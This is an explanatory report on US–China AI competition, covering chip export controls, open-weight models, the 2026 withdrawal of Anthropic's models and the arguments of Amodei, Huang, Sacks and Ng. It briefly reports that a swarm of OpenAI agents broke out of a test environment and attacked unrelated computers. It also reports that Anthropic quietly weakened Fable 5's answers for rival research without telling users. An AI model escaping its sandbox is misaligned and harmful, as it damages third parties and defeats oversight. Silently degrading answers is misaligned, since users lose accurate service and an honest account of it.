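# Competition between US and Chinese AI developers, and how national security measures affect their relative pace

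## The developers, the states and the two kinds of restriction

Companies in the United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and both governments treat the competition as a matter of national security. Since October 2022 the US government has limited which computer chips Chinese companies may buy, and in June 2026 it also made an American developer withdraw two of its models. The Chinese government restricts exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and decides how many American chips may enter the country. Supporters of the American measures think they protect the US lead, while critics think some of them shrink it by driving customers away from American companies or pushing Chinese companies to build replacements.

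### The developers and what they need

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021; and Google, which makes Gemini. In China, Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud provider, develops the Qwen models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot develops Kimi, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) develops GLM, and MiniMax makes chat and video models.

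All of them need compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Training takes thousands of advanced chips working together for weeks or months. Running a finished model for customers, called inference, takes more chips as more people use it. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Google also designs its own chips, and Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative, the Ascend. Chinese chips still trail Nvidia's. Chinese rivals have yet to match the capabilities of the H200, which is not Nvidia's newest product, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Krywko's *China's Kimi K3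 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (2026).

The other inputs are harder for a government to police. Much training data comes from the public internet, which developers in both countries can collect. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and those outputs cross borders as ordinary text. Researchers change employers and countries. Developers also need money to buy the other inputs. Google and Alibaba can pay for AI out of older businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on investors and on revenue from their models, so an order that takes a model off the market also reduces their budget for the next one. Chips, by contrast, are physical goods made in a handful of factories, which is a large part of why American policy began with them.

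### Closed services and open weights

A trained model consists of its weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. They run these models in data centers and charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. Such a model is less open than traditional open-source software, because users usually cannot rebuild it without the full training data and methods, which developers seldom publish.

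Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, describes Chinese labs as "the global default" for open-weight AI. But Google and OpenAI have published the weights of smaller models, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest ones closed.

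A closed model brings in revenue directly, and its developer can cut off abusive users or change the safeguards for everyone at once. Sun Zhanqing, a Chinese policy researcher, argued in the Huxiu essay *美国AI开放权重呼声升高，中国模型竞争力促成双轨战略* (2026) that open models bring developers, deployments and influence over technical standards. Krywko inferred from Moonshot's case that publishing weights also helps a company short of chips, because other organizations can run the model on their own computers and its use can spread well beyond what its maker could serve. Publishing weights probably also reassures foreign customers who would rather not send their data to a Chinese company.

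President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that China must encourage open source and sharing, but in the same speech he called for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance these aims. If it restricted publication, one of the main differences between the US and Chinese industries would narrow.

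American companies disagree about open weights, mostly according to what they sell. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter on July 24, 2026 urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Nvidia profits from compute whoever makes the model, so more open models mean a larger market for its chips, as Sun noted. Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the cheap Chinese models, have stressed the security risks of highly capable models and lobbied for more scrutiny. These commercial interests are a reason to check both sides' figures, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

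Whether a model's weights are public also determines whether a government can withdraw it. A company can shut off a closed model within hours if an official orders it to, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The US government also has little power over a Chinese company that publishes them.

### Limits on China's access and limits on US releases

Public debate often conflates two policies that affect different companies. Limits on China's access keep chips, rented compute or model outputs from Chinese developers. Limits on US releases hold back an American model or restrict who may use it, and can come from a government order, a government request or the developer's own decision. According to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing ..." (October 2026), in mid-2026 the Commerce Department forced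 Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A government can adopt either policy, both or neither:

| | **No limits on US releases** | **Limits on US releases** |
|---|---|---|
| **No limits on China's access** | Companies sell chips and models to almost anyone. This was roughly the US position before October 2022, apart from measures against particular firms such as Huawei. | Chips flow freely, but American developers hold back models that officials consider dangerous. The US has not tried this. |
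| **Limits on China's access** | Chips bound for China need a license, while American developers release models as they see fit. This was broadly the US position from October 2022 until mid-2026. | Chip controls stay in force and officials also hold back American models, as in June 2026. |

The two policies affect the gap between the countries differently. Chip controls are meant to slow Chinese developers, and their main cost to Americans is lost sales. A release limit first restricts an American developer. It could still protect a lead if it keeps rivals from distilling the model or criminals from misusing it, but it might also lead customers to switch to a Chinese competitor. Someone can consistently support chip controls and oppose release limits. Evidence that chip controls work or fail is therefore little help in judging whether withholding models works.

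Some measures belong to both categories. A ban on sending a model's weights abroad keeps them from Chinese developers and also restricts how the American owner can deploy the model. The same legal instrument can also be used for both kinds of restriction. The Commerce Department used export controls, which were designed to keep goods from foreign adversaries, to take Anthropic's models off the market.

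### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government license before sending a listed technology to certain countries or people. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the current legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules, and Commerce alone investigates and punishes violations, according to the congressional audit agency GAO. The act lets BIS change its rules without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, so a new requirement may already be in force when a company learns of it.

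An exporter starts with a control list, which gives each item a classification number. That number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use determine whether the sale needs a license. If it does, BIS and other agencies review the application under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open and allows officials to attach conditions. Much of the American argument over chips for China has been about which of these two policies should apply to which chip.

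BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers. Its Entity List names foreign companies and other organizations that officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a license to send them controlled items. BIS added Z.ai, under its old name, in January 2025. Listed companies can try to buy through unlisted affiliates, so in September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties. The US suspended the rule about six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China.

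Export rules for advanced chips depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is located. They cover any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Japan therefore needs a license for chips that a Japanese firm might buy without one. Renting posed a different problem because a Chinese developer with remote access, meaning that it uses chips in someone else's data center over a network, never takes delivery of them. BIS did not act against large-scale renting of this kind until November 2026.

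If an employer in California gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the same office, US law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". The rule exempts permanent US residents but covers engineers on work visas. AI developers employ many researchers from abroad, so a control on a model can also restrict which of the company's own staff may work on it.

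American rules also cover goods that never enter the US. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a license for an item from a foreign factory if the item was made using American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every factory that makes advanced chips uses some American tools, so BIS can regulate a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia. The rules can apply even to Chinese products. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

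### The measures in order

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips and of equipment for making them.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licenses worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of the most powerful closed models.
- **May 13, 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 15, 2026:** BIS moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.
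- **May 31, 2026:** BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need licenses for advanced chips.
- **June 12, 2026:** The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which return on July 1.
- **November 19, 2026:** A BIS rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

The stated aim of the controls has widened. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described the 2022 controls as directed at exports that would advance China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts". Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule that made it easier to sell chips to China, also cited a need to maintain American "technological superiority". Morrison Foerster's *BIS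 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term trend toward tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The number of rules does seem to have grown, but it is less clear that they have become stricter, given the non-enforcement of 2025 and the loosening of January 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious of these measures, the AI Diffusion Rule, never came into operation. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office, and it would have expanded controls on China and some other countries into a worldwide licensing system. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a law firm's guide for exporters, explains how it would have worked.

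The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive advanced chips with few obstacles. China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a quota for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals about 50,000 H200 chips. A government that gave Washington adequate security assurances could get up to twice as much. American cloud companies could obtain a general authorization to build data centers abroad, but only if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and placed no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the partner group.

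The same rule created the first US control on model weights, covering models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Companies would have needed a license to send these weights abroad, except to secure facilities in partner countries. Applications for recipients based outside those countries would have faced a presumption of denial. A version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US export controls.

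BIS exempted open-weight models, consistent with its general policy of not controlling published material. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, presumably because there is little point in restricting a model when rivals can download a better one. The scope of the American control therefore depended on what other developers released. Each time a Chinese developer released a stronger open model, some American weights could have become exempt, and if open models had caught up entirely, the control would no longer have covered any weights.

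Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Chip firms and several allied governments objected, and two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. The rule was not repealed for another 18 months, which left exporters unsure which parts restated older requirements that still applied. The May 2026 confirmation about Chinese subsidiaries addressed one such doubt. The November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights but kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that the Diffusion Rule had introduced.

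### China's own levers

The Chinese government also imposes restrictions, the most powerful of which are on minerals. China dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. It introduced export controls on some of them in April 2025 and greatly widened the controls that October, adding industrial diamonds and battery technology. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. In exchange, the US suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025).

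Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but both governments extended them to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026; Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The United States is thus using a rule about who may buy sensitive technology to bargain for minerals, which makes it hard to read US controls at any moment as a judgment about security alone.

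China has a similar arrangement for gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. A 2024 notice generally prohibited their export to the United States. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the ministry of commerce had extended a suspension of that ban to January 27, 2027, but that sales to the American military remain forbidden.

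China can also refuse to buy American chips. The US had approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms by May 2026, but Chinese officials let in only small numbers. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cited analysts who thought the Chinese government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. That fits a July report in The Information that officials would permit limited purchases for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

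By early November about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Chinese developers wanted the chips, as shown by the mainland price of an eight-chip H200 server, which had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. The Chinese government therefore caused at least part of China's chip shortage in late 2026, and counting the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies lack would overstate the effect of American controls. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

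## The case for keeping chips and models from China

Supporters of strict limits on China's access to chips and models usually begin their argument with compute, because they think it is the input that the United States leads in most clearly and that its government can best control. They also expect AI to speed up AI research soon, which could turn a lead in compute into a much larger lead in AI ability. Finally, they think an authoritarian government with the best AI would endanger other countries.

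The best-known advocate of this view is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His company competes with cheap Chinese models and was preparing for a stock market listing in 2026, so it would gain commercially from much of what he asks for. He held this view well before the listing. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, a 2025 opinion article in the Wall Street Journal, he and former White House official Matt Pottinger called for strong export controls and predicted that AI would probably outdo Nobel Prize winners by 2027.

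### Why compute comes first

A policy paper from Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead in the ability, adoption and worldwide distribution of AI because policymakers tightened chip controls, disrupted distillation and sped up the use of AI at home. In the other, China is close to the frontier because policymakers left the controls as they were or loosened them. According to The Decoder, the paper cites an analysis that put Huawei's total computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

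Chinese models are not far behind American ones, which is surprising if the difference in chips is that large. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting American chips in foreign data centers and distilling American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company again urged tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation.

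This explanation may well be right, but it makes the case hard to test, because supporters can take a Chinese lag as evidence that the controls work and Chinese gains as evidence that they need tightening. Measuring how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from leaks and how much from their own research would settle the matter.

### How a lead in compute could grow

Chips would matter even more under recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. A country with six times as many chips could run roughly six times as many automated researchers and more of their experiments. Their discoveries would improve the next generation of automated researchers. A country that started with fewer chips might then fall further behind each month, even if it made no mistakes.

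*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, which researches the Chinese economy, identified the main point in dispute as whether models that build their successors without human help would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects. The months before such models arrive matter far more if the lead would be decisive. Rhodium judged that such models are not yet possible but may be near. It estimated that strict enforcement could double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from six times China's to twelve.

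Supporters therefore care a lot about when a chip is sold. A chip that reaches China in 2026 would run during the years they consider decisive, while one that arrives in 2032 might not matter. This helps explain why Amodei used such strong language at Davos in January 2026, soon after BIS opened the way for H200 sales. He compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security* (2026). He also said the US was several years ahead in chipmaking, and he thought the sales could shrink that lead.

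### Amodei's argument for slowing down

In September 2026, Amodei tied chip controls to a proposal that developers must improve their models more slowly, which seems at first to work against American leadership (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked computers unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He also thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended, could greatly reduce the danger.

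A company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. Amodei therefore wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, backed by regulation that covers every leading American developer.

He wrote that the slowdown is "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian governments. If the American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects overtake them. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) criticizes this condition.

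Chip controls matter so much to this plan because they let American developers slow down for longer before China catches up. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are nine months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. If the Americans drop to half speed, the Chinese catch up after 18 months. By then, American models are nine months behind where they would have been, a delay equal to the original lead. If chip controls also cut Chinese progress to three quarters of its former speed, catching up takes 36 months and the same slowdown delays American models by 18 months. Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, so unless the American lead is already that long, he needs China to slow down too.

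In an essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He also wanted action against smuggling, remote access, unauthorized distillation and the theft of model weights. He predicted that carrying out these measures well would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States seeks technological dominance.

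Two parts of this argument are somewhat in tension. Amodei warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead of American ones that slowed down too much. But Anthropic attributes much of China's recent progress to distillation, and a developer that learns from American models has less to learn when those models improve more slowly. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic thinks, slowing down would probably shrink the American lead less quickly than a calculation that treats the two countries' progress as independent would suggest.

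The essay's least developed argument is that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were working to prevent, and that even if they avoided these they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Shultz objected that Amodei offered no evidence that Chinese developers care less about alignment. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but found the rest "more asserted than demonstrated". Even with a better model, someone has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units that fly the drones. A supporter could answer that sufficiently capable AI would speed up manufacturing too, but this assumes AI much more powerful than today's.

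Amodei doesn't rule out cooperation with Beijing, and Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, listed the four agreements he considered. Amodei thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, but expected joint testing of models before release to be hard to enforce. He thought a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the Cold War treaties that capped nuclear arsenals, was at the edge of what is possible, and a full pause was unlikely any time soon. Chip controls would have to preserve the American lead for as long as the more ambitious agreements weren't feasible.

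The follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), kept this structure and added a legislative program. Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This limit would make American developers give up part of the process that is supposed to make a compute lead grow, so the plan depends even more on China being unable to use that process first. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered worries about China by saying that the US has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei endorsed three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

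### Supporters disagree about American models

Amodei wants limits on American models as well as on chips for China. Parekh explained that Amodei's November proposals would let a government agency, or evaluators it licenses, test frontier models, and would let the government block a release or even a training run. Amodei preferred limits based on a model's capabilities over limits on compute, because they reward developers for making models safer.

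Amodei had also asked the government in June to block dangerous AI, days before the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models. His November essay asked for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He accepts that officials should have the power to block models, so his objection to the June order seems to be about how they decided. In July, while American companies were arguing over Moonshot's Kimi K3, he said that he opposed selling chips to China but did not oppose open-weight models as such, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

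Saif Khan, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, objected to the combination of policies in force that June. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* quotes him as saying that it was "a gift to China" to ban Fable, one of the two withdrawn models, while selling China the chips to develop its own version. Withholding a model takes it away from American users whether or not the US sells China chips. It can protect a lead only until a rival builds something equivalent, and chip sales shorten that time.

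Few of the licensed chips had reached China when Khan spoke, so he was describing likely future harm more than harm already done. His objection would also be much weaker if Washington stopped the chip sales. Niels Provos, a former head of security teams at Google and Stripe, said in the same article that the order pushed companies around the world toward Chinese open-weight models. Stopping the sales would not weaken that complaint much, because customers could still switch in response to the order.

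Others who favor chip controls want more caution at home than Amodei does. Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, supports the three bills but considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggested that smuggled chips and stolen technology could keep China's lag to one or two years, when it might otherwise be four or five. Those figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, stopping the smuggling and theft would extend the US lead enough to offset the delay from a good deal of safety regulation.

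### What the view needs to be true

The case rests on three factual claims: that the controls constrain Chinese developers, that Chinese substitutes will come slowly, and that a lead of months matters.

Some of the best evidence that a shortage of chips holds back Chinese AI developers comes from Chinese executives. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Neither had an obvious reason to make American policy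 look effective, though an executive whose company is behind might prefer to blame a shortage of chips. Both also spoke before Chinese officials began holding back H200 chips that Washington had approved.

Supporters of the controls think they have been too weak. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough. If so, the record since 2022 is a poor guide to the benefits or harms of strict controls.

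The Huawei figures are only a partial measure of China's ability to find substitutes for US chips. Huawei's share can fall while its output rises, if Nvidia's output rises faster. To train one excellent model, a Chinese developer needs enough chips in one place, from any source, rather than a supply equal to Nvidia's worldwide production. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's ability to keep making models near the frontier depended on getting chips at a much larger scale. His argument doesn't require China to stay dependent on foreign chips forever. If the next three to five years really are the decisive period, controls could have served their purpose even if they drove China to build a competitive chip industry by 2035.

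The case depends most on the claim about months, which has the least direct evidence behind it. If progress is gradual, a rival six months behind has the models the leader had six months ago, which are still useful for most things. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy suited to gradual progress, in which China accepts a lag in models but puts AI into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than the Americans do. Chip controls could then preserve the American lead in models without giving the United States the better-equipped factories or army.

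## The case for selling and releasing widely

Opponents of the restrictions make two arguments, and many people accept only one. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar in 2025, argue that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, argues that withholding American models leads customers to look for suppliers who can't cut them off. In 2026 the Trump administration acted on the first argument and against the second. In January it opened the way for H200 chip sales to China, and in June it stopped Anthropic from offering its best models to foreigners.

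### Huang's argument from dependence

Huang wrote to two House committees on December 1, 2026 that if American suppliers can't sell in China, Huawei will have a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). He compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became the leading equipment supplier. The comparison shows what a company can do with a large home market, but American export bans did not create Huawei's lead in 5G.

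The dependence he has in mind comes mostly from software. AI developers write programs for a particular family of chips, using CUDA for Nvidia's and CANN for Huawei's. Moving programs from one to the other takes several months and hundreds of developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns U.S. AI hardware export rules could backfire*. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to switch. If it can't buy them, it has to switch, and its engineers then fix problems in Huawei's software for all later users. In October 2025, Huang said that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that it was a mistake not to have them building on American technology, Fortune (2025) reported.

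Chinese open-weight models could spread this effect abroad. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. When Patel objected that DeepSeek's models could run on any chip, Huang asked him to suppose that DeepSeek optimized one for Huawei's design. People in other countries who downloaded that model would have a reason to buy Huawei hardware, so Nvidia's lost sales in China would also lead it to lose customers elsewhere. This seems to be the best part of Huang's case, because it explains why Americans should care which chips a Chinese company uses.

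Sales also bring in money for research. Huang has put China's AI chip market at $50 billion a year. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that American technology companies can invest so much in innovation because they lead world markets, and that export controls had nothing to do with it (*Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*). But licensed sales have brought in little so far. H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes, partly because Chinese officials blocked some of them. Bloomberg analysts estimated in December 2025 that the H200 could earn about $10 billion a year in China if the Chinese government let it in. Sales to China also add little to Nvidia's research budget if the company can sell every chip it makes to Americans.

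Huang told the House committees that national security requires some limits on sales, and that within them "America is stronger when US companies compete — and win", according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. He repeated that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but left out the warning about Huawei. He also admitted that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

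Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends, and senators of both parties have said so. John Kennedy, a Republican, said in December 2025 that Huang was not the person to ask for objective advice on selling technology to China, according to Fortune (2025). At the December 2026 hearing, Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, accused him of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He was testifying amid an investigation into whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, had passed chips to China, which hurt his credibility. Mueller, who doesn't sell chips, reaches a similar conclusion about the controls, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting Huang.

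### Sacks's plan to take sales from Huawei

Sacks defended a narrower policy. In July 2025 he opposed selling China the latest American chips but wanted to sell it older ones to take market share from Huawei, according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). The administration used the same reasoning when it approved H200 sales to China that December. The chip was about 18 months behind Nvidia's newest, and officials judged that Huawei already offered systems of comparable power by linking hundreds of its weaker processors together. If they were right, the H200 would give Chinese buyers little they couldn't get at home, and Huawei would lose sales.

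In October 2025 Sacks said the wider aim was for the world to run on an American "stack" of chips, models and software (Bloomberg's *White House AI Czar Defends Trump Approach to China* (2025)). He proposed to judge the AI race by global market share, with the United States winning if American technology had about 80 percent of the market in five years, and China winning if Huawei chips and DeepSeek models did. He thought the Biden administration had pushed the Gulf states toward Chinese suppliers by refusing them chips.

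Market share is a reasonable measure for the Gulf, where buyers are not trying to overtake American developers, but it works less well for China. When Moonshot or DeepSeek buys an Nvidia chip, Nvidia's market share rises and so does a Chinese competitor's computing power, but Sacks's measure includes only the first. This omission explains much of his disagreement with Amodei, who would see a strong Chinese model trained on American chips as a failure of policy, while Sacks would see it as a partial success.

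The plan also required China to accept the chips. Days after President Trump approved the H200, Sacks said that the Chinese government had figured out the plan and was keeping the chips from buyers to protect Huawei, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Chinese companies had also shunned the H20, a weaker chip that Trump allowed earlier that year. This partly supports Huang and Sacks, since Chinese officials would have little reason to keep American chips out if they thought the chips posed no threat to Huawei. But it also means that Washington can't make China dependent on American chips just by offering to sell them.

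### Why withheld models might drive customers away

Ng made the argument about models in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), an essay he wrote after the Commerce Department's June order. The order required a license before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company responded by shutting off Fable for everyone. Ng thought governments around the world, including American allies, had now seen how suddenly the United States could take a model away and would sensibly invest in alternatives.

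He gave two precedents. China's chip industry progressed slowly for decades, then sped up once the United States restricted its supplies, and American efforts to find other sources of rare earths sped up once China threatened to withhold them. On this view, the damage doesn't depend on how long a cutoff lasts. Anthropic's models were back within three weeks, but customers still know it can happen again.

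Ng blamed Anthropic as well as the government. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's usefulness for research on competing language models. At first it weakened answers without telling the affected users, but it began disclosing this after complaints. Ng objected that Anthropic was using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors, and that such sudden changes make developers wary of relying on any closed model. He has an interest in open access himself, because he teaches AI developers and funds start-ups that build on other companies' models.

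Ng also quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, who had mocked Anthropic's warnings about its own technology as "incredible marketing" and compared them to selling bomb shelters to people you have threatened to bomb. Altman's complaint was about sales technique, but Ng applied it to policy, adding that a company that advertises its product as a weapon makes officials more likely to restrict it.

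Like Niels Provos, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo expected the order to send customers elsewhere. He told Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, that it was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to consider France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, as well as Chinese models. Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 at about the same time, advertised that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

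A bank that has built its customer service around a closed model could lose the service overnight, so it might accept a somewhat weaker open-weight model that it can keep on its own computers. That model could be American, which is one reason to take Huang's support for open models seriously despite Nvidia's commercial interest in them. In mid-2026, however, most of the capable open models were Chinese, and cheap. Gordon put the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48 per million tokens of output and that of Fable 5 at $50. With a price difference that large, it is hard to tell how many customers would have left closed models even without the risk of losing access.

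### Leadership through wide adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a broader reason to care about adoption in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry, most benefit the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, which usually takes decades. Many accounts of economic rivalry instead assume that the country that invents a new technology and dominates the industry around it pulls ahead.

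Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but its economy did not overtake America's, though many people had expected it to. American businesses made wider use of computers. Ding argues that wide use requires a large supply of competent engineers, so training many ordinary engineers matters more than employing the few best.

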